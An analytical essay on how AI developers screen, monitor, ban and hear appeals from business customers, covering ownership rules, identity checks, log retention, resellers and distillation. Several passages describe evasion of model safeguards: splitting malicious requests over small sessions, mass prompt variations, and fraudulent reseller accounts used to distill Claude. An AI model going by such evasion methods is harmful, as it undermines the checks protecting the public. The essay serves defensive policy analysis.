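Suppose that two barred companies, unconnected on paper, each own 30 per cent of the applicant directly. Neither has a majority, so a reviewer who examines one owner at a time would approve the application. The Treasury adds the stakes together and gets 60 per cent. It does not need evidence that the owners cooperate, which would be hard to find, particularly if both answer to the same government. The drawback is that the rule also covers a company whose two barred shareholders are rivals and have never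 voted together.

Anthropic's 2025 announcement did not mention adding different owners' stakes together. However, it referred to ownership by "companies" in unsupported regions, so the natural reading is that two 30 per cent stakes count as 60 per cent.

The table compares the two rules. In the second column, "barred" means on the Treasury's list, and in the third it means based in an unsupported region. In every case the applicant and any holding company are in a country that Anthropic serves.

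| Who owns the applicant | Treasury's 50 per cent rule | Anthropic's rule, including control |
|---|---|---|
| Barred parent owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% | Refuse | Refuse, since the parent has control |
| Two barred owners hold 30% each | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| One barred owner holds exactly 50% | Refuse | Refuse only if the owner has control |
| One barred owner holds 40% and appoints most directors | Pass, with a warning to be careful | Refuse, if control is enough without a majority |
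| One barred owner holds 25% directly, plus 49% of a holding company that owns 60% | Pass | Depends on how Anthropic counts indirect stakes |

In the last case, tracing majorities is the more lenient method. The barred owner lacks a majority of the holding company, so the Treasury ignores that route and counts only the direct 25 per cent. Multiplying gives 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.294, and adding the direct stake makes 54.4 per cent. If the holding company's other shareholders are small and rarely vote, the barred owner probably controls the applicant in practice. A careful reviewer would do both calculations and ask about voting rights and board appointments if either result reached the limit.

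### Deciding and checking again

After these steps, the reviewer may still not know who owns the applicant. A developer might reasonably accept some doubt for ordinary access, since the applicant could get similar help elsewhere. But it should refuse access to a tier that includes exploit development until the applicant has explained every large stake, because otherwise the applicants that hide their owners best would get access most easily.

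How much proof the reviewer needs also matters after approval. Until November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy allowed it to suspend or cut off customers if it learned that they had broken the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) now allows it to act if it suspects that they have. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new version also adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use.

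The lower standard suits the case of the translation agency, because a developer without police powers can rarely prove that a director is a front. It also makes mistakes more likely, so the milder responses are important. A reviewer with a weak suspicion can limit an account while the customer sends more evidence, instead of closing it at once. The reviewer still cannot refuse all lenders, because the policy does not ban any line of business outright.

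An approval can go out of date because a customer's owners can change. A gang can buy a respectable company after it has passed the check, and a government can nationalise a telephone operator. The reviewer should repeat the check at fixed intervals and whenever there is a reason to, such as a sale, new directors, an addition to a sanctions list or a sudden change in where requests come from. A computer can search the lists again every night at almost no cost, but tracing the owners again takes staff time, so a developer will probably reserve it for customers in higher tiers.

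Repeated checks can also look arbitrary to the customer. EconoTimes reports that one Claude user said they passed a review on 31 October 2026, then faced a second on 12 November and lost the account. Another said that a review had accepted a Chinese passport but that Anthropic later revoked access. These are the users' own versions of events, and Anthropic may have had reasons that they did not know or mention.

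### Tests with invented customers

No developer has published a test of how often its identity checks fail, so the best evidence comes from other industries, where researchers have posed as customers.

For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested firms that set up companies for a fee. Under international standards, these firms should establish who their customers are. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company and as much confidentiality as possible, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the content of the emails. Some described a customer with no obvious risk, while others showed signs of corruption or links to terrorism. Some mentioned the identity rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them.

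In 48 per cent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties, but offering to pay more made them much less likely to demand certified documents. Firms were more careful with the customer who might have been financing terrorism. They also replied less often to the customer who seemed corrupt, but those that did reply were less likely than usual to ask for certified documents.

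The random variation makes this strong evidence about what changes a firm's behaviour. The percentages are a less reliable guide to how many anonymous companies the researchers could have obtained, because they never completed a purchase and some firms might have asked for documents later. The study is also more than a decade old, and many countries have since tightened their rules.

Even so, the results matter to an AI developer because it relies on company documents that firms like these produce. If 22 per cent of willing firms ask for nothing, somebody who gets replies from ten of them has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such firm (1 − 0.78¹⁰), assuming the firms behave independently. A registration certificate is therefore weak evidence of who owns a company. The effect of extra payment suggests that money could also influence the developer's own staff, since a large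 customer is worth more to a sales team than a small one. The people who approve customers should therefore not earn commission on them.

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer comparison, because they too sell something that thousands of scientists use honestly and a few people could use to do harm. In 2006 a Guardian journalist used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA, altered to be harmless, and the supplier posted it to a house in London. This was a single order, placed when many suppliers did little screening.

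In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported a much larger test, which they ran with the FBI's approval. They used simple methods to disguise fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. This result is alarming, but it is better evidence about checks on orders than about checks on people, because a supplier that does not recognise a dangerous sequence has little reason to question the buyer. The test therefore cannot show how many suppliers would have sent an undisguised sequence to a stranger.

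AI developers face a similar problem if they ask for identification only after a classifier flags a request. A user whose requests look harmless may never have to prove who they are. Anthropic's cyber tiers avoid this by verifying customers before giving them access.

### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A company that collects passports and selfies holds what an identity thief wants. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an attack on an outside supplier. An AI developer's records could be even more sensitive because they may link names to private conversations. A government could also demand those records by court order.

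To avoid keeping identity documents, a developer can have a specialist company examine them, report only whether the customer passed, and then delete them. This leaves less data for a thief to take from the developer, but it may just move the store of documents to the specialist. Discord's data loss came through a supplier. A developer that keeps nothing also cannot recognise a banned customer who comes back with the same passport.

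One compromise is to store a scrambled code calculated from the passport number instead of the number itself. When someone applies, the developer can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches a code from a banned account. The developer has to include a secret key in the calculation and store it separately. Otherwise, someone who stole the codes could run every possible passport number through the same calculation until one matched.

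A better approach is to ask for identity documents only when customers want a dangerous capability. Most people would then never have to hand over a passport. Fraudsters could still use the ordinary model anonymously, but checking everyone would add less protection than it seems to, because a determined fraud ring can find someone with a clean passport.

Some people cannot pass an identity check. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, many of them refugees or poor people in countries with weak registries. Few are likely to seek access to advanced cyber tools, but a check on every account would also keep them from using AI for translation and medical advice.

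A trusted organisation could vouch for some people who lack suitable documents. Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) propose this for AI tools that design proteins. Research institutions would vet their own scientists and take responsibility for them, while the companies hosting the tools would screen outputs and watch for behaviour that did not fit the declared research. The institution already knows its staff, so the host would not need to collect their passports. Nobody has tested the proposal in practice, and it would leave out scientists without an institution. It would also give access to some people who should not have it. The two engineering undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking hacking group attended a real university that could have vouched for them.

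People from unsupported countries have a different complaint, since their documents may be valid. According to EconoTimes and Meduza, Anthropic's rule depends on where individuals are and who controls companies, and Chinese or Russian citizenship alone does not exclude anyone. Yet in October 2026 Meduza reported that users said Anthropic had banned them after verification showed a Russian passport. Other users with Chinese passports kept their accounts. A passport is poor evidence for this rule because it shows citizenship, not residence. An exiled Russian journalist in Berlin and an official in Moscow could present the same kind of document.

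A ban by citizenship would fall heavily on exiles, including some of the people authoritarian governments most want to silence. Supporters of a stricter rule could argue that these governments also put pressure on citizens abroad, often through relatives at home. A fairer check would accept a residence permit or a recent tax document, tell users why they failed and have a human reviewer reconsider the decision. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had run or accounts it had closed, so outsiders cannot tell how often it shuts out people its own rule allows.

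## Judging what the customer will do, before and after approval

The lender from the first section passes every identity check, but the reviewer still has to judge what the lender will do with the model. This judgement is hardest when a business cheats people under its own name.

This is difficult partly because the same request can serve opposite purposes. The lender might ask the model to sort customers' messages by how worried the writers sound. Another lender could send an identical request because it wants to offer struggling borrowers a payment holiday. The difference is in what each lender's staff do with the list, which the developer cannot see.

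The harmful use may also be legal. Selling expensive credit to anxious people can break consumer law in one country but not in another, so a customer with a clean regulatory record may still be exploiting people. A developer can forbid the practice in its terms of use, but it then has to decide when hard selling becomes exploitation.

Some applicants, like the local staff of the sham research centre in Latin America, do not know the real purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that ultimately aimed to make biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

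### Checks before approval

A reviewer usually begins by asking the applicant to declare its end use. An answer such as "improving customer service" is too vague to check, so the reviewer should ask what the model will do, whose data it will process, who will see the output and what will happen to people as a result. A lender, for example, might write that the model will draft replies to questions about late payments, and that staff will read each reply before sending it. This may be a lie, but it is specific enough to compare with the lender's later use of the model.

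Detailed questions can also expose an inconsistent story. The procurement manager in Moscow, who used Claude to buy goods for Russian customers, claimed that some German-made magnetic sensors were for civilian biomedical work. The emails to suppliers described the buyer as working for a research organisation, without naming it, and requested delivery to Russia. A supplier could have asked for the organisation's name and checked whether it did biomedical research.

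The developer's contract sets out what customers may not do. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring by law enforcement, but allows some back-office and analytical work. Legal, financial and employment uses must also meet extra requirements, such as human oversight and telling people they are dealing with AI. Since September 2025 these requirements have applied only where consumers see the model's output.

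A chatbot that talked to the lender's borrowers would therefore have to meet the extra requirements. A list of anxious borrowers that went only to the sales team might not have to, and the same may be true of a product that another company built to sell such lists to lenders. Other clauses may still forbid the practice. But a contract cannot reveal a breach, so its main use is to let the developer demand an explanation or end the service after finding one.

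Developers can send sensitive applications to more experienced reviewers. Sensitive applications might include any use that ranks people, decides who gets credit or sends messages in very large numbers. A reviewer could ask the lender how it pays its sales staff. If staff earn commission on loans to the people the model picks out, they have a reason to exploit those people, whatever the lender promises in its application. The reviewer could also ask for the lender's complaints record and its written policy on customers in difficulty.

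References help, but an offender may also have done honest work. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If that is true, each company's records would have shown a payment for legitimate security research.

Approving only a narrow use makes the reviewer less dependent on the applicant's honesty. OpenAI lists "approved-use scoping" among the controls on GPT-5.5-Cyber, and says wider access requires more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission. A developer could limit a penetration tester to systems whose owners have agreed to the test. It could approve the lender for drafting replies and require a new application before the lender analyses its whole customer base. Automatic controls can enforce limits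 on systems or volume, but they cannot detect why somebody wants a list.

### When offenders are rare

Because most applicants are honest, even an accurate screen is unreliable grounds for refusal. Suppose 200,000 organisations apply for access and 200 of them intend serious misuse. An initial screen catches 90 per cent of the bad applicants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Staff then review everyone flagged, keeping 90 per cent of the bad applicants on the list and clearing 95 per cent of the honest ones. The final list contains 162 bad applicants and about 200 honest ones.

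| | Bad applicants | Honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 200 | 199,800 |
| Flagged by the screen | 180 | 3,996 |
| Refused after staff review | 162 | about 200 |
| Admitted | 38 | about 199,600 |

The screen flags 4,176 applicants, of whom 180 are bad, or about 4 per cent. If the developer refused everyone flagged, it would turn away 22 honest organisations for each bad one. With staff review, it refuses only 362 organisations, but more than half of them are still honest. Of the 38 bad applicants admitted, the screen missed 20 and staff wrongly cleared 18.

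These figures also show how many reviewers the developer needs. If a proper review of purpose takes two hours, 4,176 reviews take about 8,350 hours, or roughly five people's work for a year. A single reviewer would have about 24 minutes for each case and would probably be much less accurate. Reviewers also need new evidence, such as an interview or a regulator's records, because someone who only rereads the form that triggered the flag is likely to repeat the screen's mistake.

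Suppose a stricter screen catches 99 per cent of bad applicants but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. If the staff review stayed as accurate as before, the developer would stop 16 more bad applicants but refuse about 800 more honest ones. It would also have almost five times as many cases to review. The stricter screen might be worthwhile for help with dangerous viruses, but not for a tool that writes marketing emails.

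A flag from the same screen is much more reliable where offenders are more common. If 2,000 organisations apply for a tier that includes exploit development and 100 of them are bad, the screen flags 90 bad applicants and 38 honest ones, so about 70 per cent of those flagged are bad. A developer therefore needs to estimate how common offenders are in each tier before deciding how much weight to give a flag.

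The developer's response should depend on the strength of the evidence as well as the possible harm. A 4 per cent chance of misuse justifies asking a question or temporarily limiting how much the customer can use the model. The chance rises to about 45 per cent after the staff review, which is enough to refuse a dangerous capability but hardly enough to ban an organisation from ordinary use. The developer should usually have evidence of actual misuse before it closes an account.

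Appeals can correct many of the remaining mistakes. Suppose all 200 honest organisations appeal, along with half of the 162 bad ones, and that appeals succeed for 80 per cent of the honest appellants and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Wrongful refusals fall from 200 to 40, while the developer admits eight more bad applicants. Whether this is a good exchange depends on what those eight could do with the model, so the developer should require more proof in appeals for the most dangerous tiers.

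### Monitoring after approval

The developer now has 38 bad customers among nearly 200,000, or about one in 5,000. If it ran every account through a classifier as accurate as the original screen, it would flag 34 of the bad customers and almost 4,000 honest ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the flags would be correct.

Combining different signs of misuse would help. If two signs were independent and each was as accurate as the screen, about 31 bad customers and 80 honest ones would show both. But signs are often related. A debt charity handles distressed messages every week, so the same classifier might flag it every week without strengthening the evidence. The developer should look for a different kind of evidence, such as a mismatch between the declared end use and the requests.

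Developers gather this evidence in several ways. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each designed to detect a particular type of harm. For API customers, Anthropic has linked warnings to the level of violations across the whole account. OpenAI has also employed human investigators to search for people using its services for fraud and act against their accounts.

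Reviewing an account's activity as a whole matters because users can split a harmful project into pieces that look harmless. One Iranian user built malware for spying on people inside the country. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine in ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

Log review might expose the lender in the same way. The lender declared that the model would answer questions about late payments. If the logs show it ranking 50,000 customers by distress and then writing sales scripts for the most distressed, the use has clearly changed. The reviewer still cannot be certain that the lender is exploiting anyone, but can stop the ranking while the lender explains it.

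Some offenders spread their work across many accounts. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news, in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. A reviewer who examined one account would have seen only part of this output. But linking accounts can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for a swarm of armed drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A link to an offender is therefore a good reason to examine an account, though it is weak evidence of what the user has done. Linking accounts is harder when users get access through a reseller instead of directly from the AI developer.

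### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

A developer can review logs only if somebody keeps them. Many business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer did not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it ended this option for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage. Its consumer services already kept conversations.

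Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the misuse the company hoped to find. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards, and espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. The platform for life scientists in unsupported countries had used a zero-retention service to hide their requests, which gave Anthropic evidence that offenders valued the lack of records.

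By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers could do so only in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

Thirty days is long enough to catch an attack that takes a week, but it may be too short to catch a dishonest business. Borrowers might not complain about the lender until months later, when they could no longer make their payments. By then the evidence would be gone, unless Anthropic had already flagged the conversations.

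Many honest customers could not accept even 30 days of data retention. Banks, hospitals and law firms have duties of confidentiality, and letting a new company hold their data may require them to change contracts and notify clients. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). A request for no data retention is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, although an offender can make the same request and give the same reasons.

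In August OpenAI previewed another approach, which it said would let it serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns in records on computers the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but cannot read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

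About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses the logs and sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff can investigate without Anthropic's employees reading anything.

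Sending flags about suspicious activity to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its API key, and its security team can recognise unusual activity better than Anthropic can. But when the customer is the offender, as with the lender, a flag about its treatment of distressed borrowers might go to the managers who planned it, and would show them which activity had attracted attention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, but its staff may have too little context to judge the lender's purpose.

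Developers should let a customer hold its own logs only if they trust it to investigate itself, and they need a way to end the arrangement. OpenAI can end zero retention for a customer, after giving written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. The notice lets an honest hospital protect its patients' records, but it also gives an offender time to stop or move elsewhere.

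According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule was still the default in November. While the new system was being phased in, eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic kept the right to withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.

### Suspension and reports to others

Once the reviewer has good evidence of misuse, the developer has to decide how quickly to act. Suspending the account at once stops the harm on that service, but it warns the offender and leaves the developer unable to watch the operation. Waiting may reveal more accounts, but more people may be harmed in the meantime. A developer should not wait if somebody is breaking into a hospital. In the lender's case, the developer could block the ranking of customers and keep the ordinary replies running, so borrowers with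 urgent questions still get answers.

Some cases also call for a report to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence, and the company banned it after human review. OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. About eight months later, according to Canadian police, the account's user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

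OpenAI did not discover that the attacker had used another account until the attacker's name became public. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary said that OpenAI would report the original account if it found it today, and promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

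More flexible criteria will probably lead to more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. Planned attacks are very rare, so the arithmetic is similar to that for the 200,000 applicants. But a mistaken visit from armed police can do far more damage than a lost account. Under a repressive government, a report could also expose a dissident to the people the developer is trying to restrict. A report about the lender should usually go to a financial or consumer regulator, but a test of imminent violence would never lead to one.

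Developers can also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement is voluntary. The forum's *Progress Update* emphasises risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, so a warning about a dishonest lender does not fit easily into this arrangement. Developers sometimes share information about less dramatic misuse, however, as OpenAI did when it alerted Anthropic to the political operation in Kenya.

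A shared warning can stop a banned customer from changing providers. But a mistaken warning can shut an honest company out of several leading models at once. The sender should therefore include its evidence and state how confident it is, and the recipient should investigate before acting. If the ban is overturned, the sender should tell everyone who received the warning.

### Published figures on bans and appeals

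Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for how many accounts the company banned in the first half of 2026, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's totals for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
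| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to correct them. The totals do not show which, because they combine bans for fraud with bans for reasons such as opening an account in an unsupported country.

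The 42,000 overturned bans equal about 0.4 per cent of all bans in the period, but we can't tell from this how many bans were wrong, because most banned users did not appeal. Some knew they had broken the rules, and others may have opened an account with a competitor instead. If 10.6 per cent of all bans had been wrong, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal.

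At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours to review, or roughly 80 full-time staff working for six months. Ten minutes may be enough to reverse an obvious error, but not to work out why a lender wanted a list of worried customers.

Social media companies reverse a larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. Many of these decisions concerned single posts, which are easier to reconsider than a pattern of behaviour, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic rejects too many appeals.

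OpenAI publishes less data that outsiders can use. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports, but no overall number of bans, appeals or reversals. It reports some European data in separate spreadsheets, but these are hard to compare with Anthropic's totals because OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

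Neither company's headline figures show how many businesses it turned away because of their intended use, or how many of those were honest. Developers could estimate this by having a new team review a random sample of refused applications without knowing the original decisions. They could do the same with approved applications to estimate how many offenders they missed.

### What a fair refusal requires

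The developer should tell a refused customer why, since the customer cannot correct a mistake it does not know about. American law already requires lenders to give specific reasons to people they turn down for credit, generally within 30 days of the application. The developer could tell the lender in our example that it had declared one use and then ranked customers by distress. If the ranking was meant to find people who needed a payment holiday, the lender could provide the letters it sent them.

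Explaining a decision can also help an offender. If a developer told the fraud ring exactly how it had connected the ring's accounts, the ring would know what to change. Banks face a similar problem, and American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and the general type of evidence, say what the customer could provide in reply, and keep the detection method secret. Someone who did not make the original decision should see all the evidence.

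Explaining a decision reveals more to some customers than to others, depending on what they are hiding. A criminal group hides its identity, so it would benefit from learning how the developer discovered it. The lender already knows how it used the model, so citing that use tells it nothing new. The interior ministry applied openly, and it gains nothing useful from learning that the developer does not assist with political surveillance. Developers therefore have less excuse for a vague refusal when they object to a customer's purpose than when they doubt its identity.

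The customer also needs a deadline for a decision on its appeal. Anthropic lets banned users log in to submit an appeal, but promises only to reply as soon as it can. A business that depends on the model could fail while it waits. A developer could promise a decision within five working days and allow limited, low-risk use in the meantime, unless the evidence pointed to serious harm.

A person should make the final decision, with enough time and authority to overrule the classifier. This is harder when the developer has kept no records. Under its new system, OpenAI lets customers support an appeal with information from their own logs. An honest customer with complete logs can use them to clear its name. Because a dishonest customer can choose what to reveal, the reviewer should ask for all records from the disputed period.

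The Digital Services Act gives some users in the EU a right to complain to the company and then take the dispute to an outside body. It also requires platforms to give reasons and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone. OpenAI's European report covers services such as ChatGPT but does not list the company's API, through which a lender would probably buy access. The outside bodies may not handle AI services either. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services whose decisions people could challenge there, all of them social media platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

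A refused customer needs a way to regain access. It might reapply after changing its practices, or accept a narrower use with closer monitoring. If an appeal succeeds, the developer should correct the customer's record as well as reopen the account, because the old flag may otherwise trigger another suspension at the next review.

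## Resellers, cloud platforms and shared accounts

A customer that loses its appeal may still be able to use the model through somebody else's account, such as that of a reseller, router or cloud platform. These services have many honest customers. A small company can use a router to try a dozen models under one contract, and a bank may prefer to buy from the cloud provider that already stores its data.

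However, the developer may see all of them as a single customer, because their requests arrive through the intermediary's account. Suppose the fraud ring from the first section fails its identity check and signs up with a reseller that has 10,000 users. Even if a classifier flags one of the ring's messages to a victim, the developer cannot tell which user sent it or which other requests came from that user. The lender benefits too, because it has never declared a purpose for the developer to compare with its actual use.

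The developer can close the reseller's account, which cuts off thousands of honest users, or leave it open and let the ring continue. To avoid this choice, the developer needs the reseller to check its users and help tell them apart.

### The distillation campaigns

Some hidden customers want to copy the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using its answers to train their own models. Developers often use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it on Claude, and the company does not sell access in China.

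| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Main evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewritten political questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
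| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest. Besides collecting good answers, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which a developer can use to train its own model to earn higher marks. It also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. In other requests, it asked for versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders that would not offend censors. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects.

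Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to see that they were connected. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

The laboratories got access through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Across the three campaigns, the average account produced only about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a per-account limit would have caught little. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by finding huge numbers of similar prompts across accounts, all targeting the same few skills.

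Anthropic has high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on metadata, IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their services. Metadata that leads to named employees is fairly specific evidence. However, Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and its post does not include a response from the laboratories. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because the three laboratories are its competitors and it used the case to argue for export controls on chips.

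The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the laboratories gained. Anthropic wrote that their rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement. If Anthropic is right, the consequences go well beyond lost sales, because a distilled model may have a dangerous skill without the original's safeguards, and its developer may publish the weights.

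After the campaigns, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation, including attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and tools to find groups of accounts that act together. It shared technical signs of the campaigns with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which offenders had exploited most often, and began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model. The stricter checks also affect students and small companies, who may have few documents to show. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little if the reseller replaces each one, so Anthropic has to find the whole network.

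### What unofficial resellers deliver

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies shadow APIs, its term for services that sell access to well-known models through their own accounts, work in countries that the developer excludes, and do not disclose how they obtain the access. The term excludes cloud platforms and routers that document where they send requests.

The team began with papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched other code for the same web addresses, and identified 17 services and 187 papers that had relied on them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results. A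 developer trying to hold these sellers responsible for their users would often not know whom to contact.

The researchers then tested three popular services in depth, checking eight models on each. They used fingerprinting, which involves sending a model carefully chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 gave answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. Three more combinations matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version.

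Performance was also worse through resellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 84 per cent of questions in a medical exam through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through the three resellers. In some tests of responses to harmful requests, a reseller's version was about twice as harmful as the official one, though from a very low level, and in others it was clearly less harmful.

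To check their method, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three that secretly substituted another model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged an honest service in 3 per cent of trials and missed a substitution in 5 per cent. A 3 per cent rate would produce fewer than one false positive in 24 checks, so such errors are unlikely to explain most of the 11 failures. However, the test cannot show that a seller meant to deceive, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not test.

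These results imply that a scammer who buys a frontier model from an unofficial reseller may receive a weaker one that was already available to everyone, so resellers' advertisements exaggerate how much restricted capability leaks out. But a deployment reviewer cannot rely on this, since some of the services passed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the official model on all three.

Buyers also take risks. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes another study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, which tested 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries. Nine of these intermediaries inserted malicious code into what they sent back, and 17 tried to use cloud passwords that the researchers had planted as bait. Many users of such services are probably honest. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where they could not buy some of the models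 directly. But the sample came from academic papers, so it cannot show how many criminals use the same sellers.

### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI once reviewed applications that other companies built on its models. In October 2022 it stopped making those companies wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register, relying on monitoring instead. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, now brings back prior approval for intermediaries by requiring anyone running a service "that enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models" to get OpenAI's review and approval first.

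Routers and gateways are the main examples of intermediaries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An approved intermediary must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and act on what it finds. It must also coordinate enforcement with other services. Huxiu takes this to mean that a user banned by one intermediary should not be able to move to another.

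These duties are hard to carry out when users are anonymous, because an intermediary can do little to investigate people it cannot identify or to keep them out after a ban. Huxiu gives the example of b.ai, a router founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which promotes anonymous payment and had more than 2 million users by July 2026. Huxiu expects that b.ai will have to change a great deal or stop offering OpenAI's models.

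An application does not need approval just because its features use an OpenAI model. Without this exemption, OpenAI would have to review a vast number of ordinary products, from spelling checkers to airline help desks. But the boundary may be hard to draw, because an application that adds only a new logo and passes whatever the user types to the model offers almost the same access as a router.

The exemption also lets some of the businesses that most need attention avoid review. A software company could build a tool that ranks borrowers by distress and sell it to the lender. The tool would count as an application, so its maker would not need approval. OpenAI's other rules, including one against exploiting people's vulnerabilities, would still apply, but OpenAI would have to discover the breach from the software company's account, which might serve many lenders.

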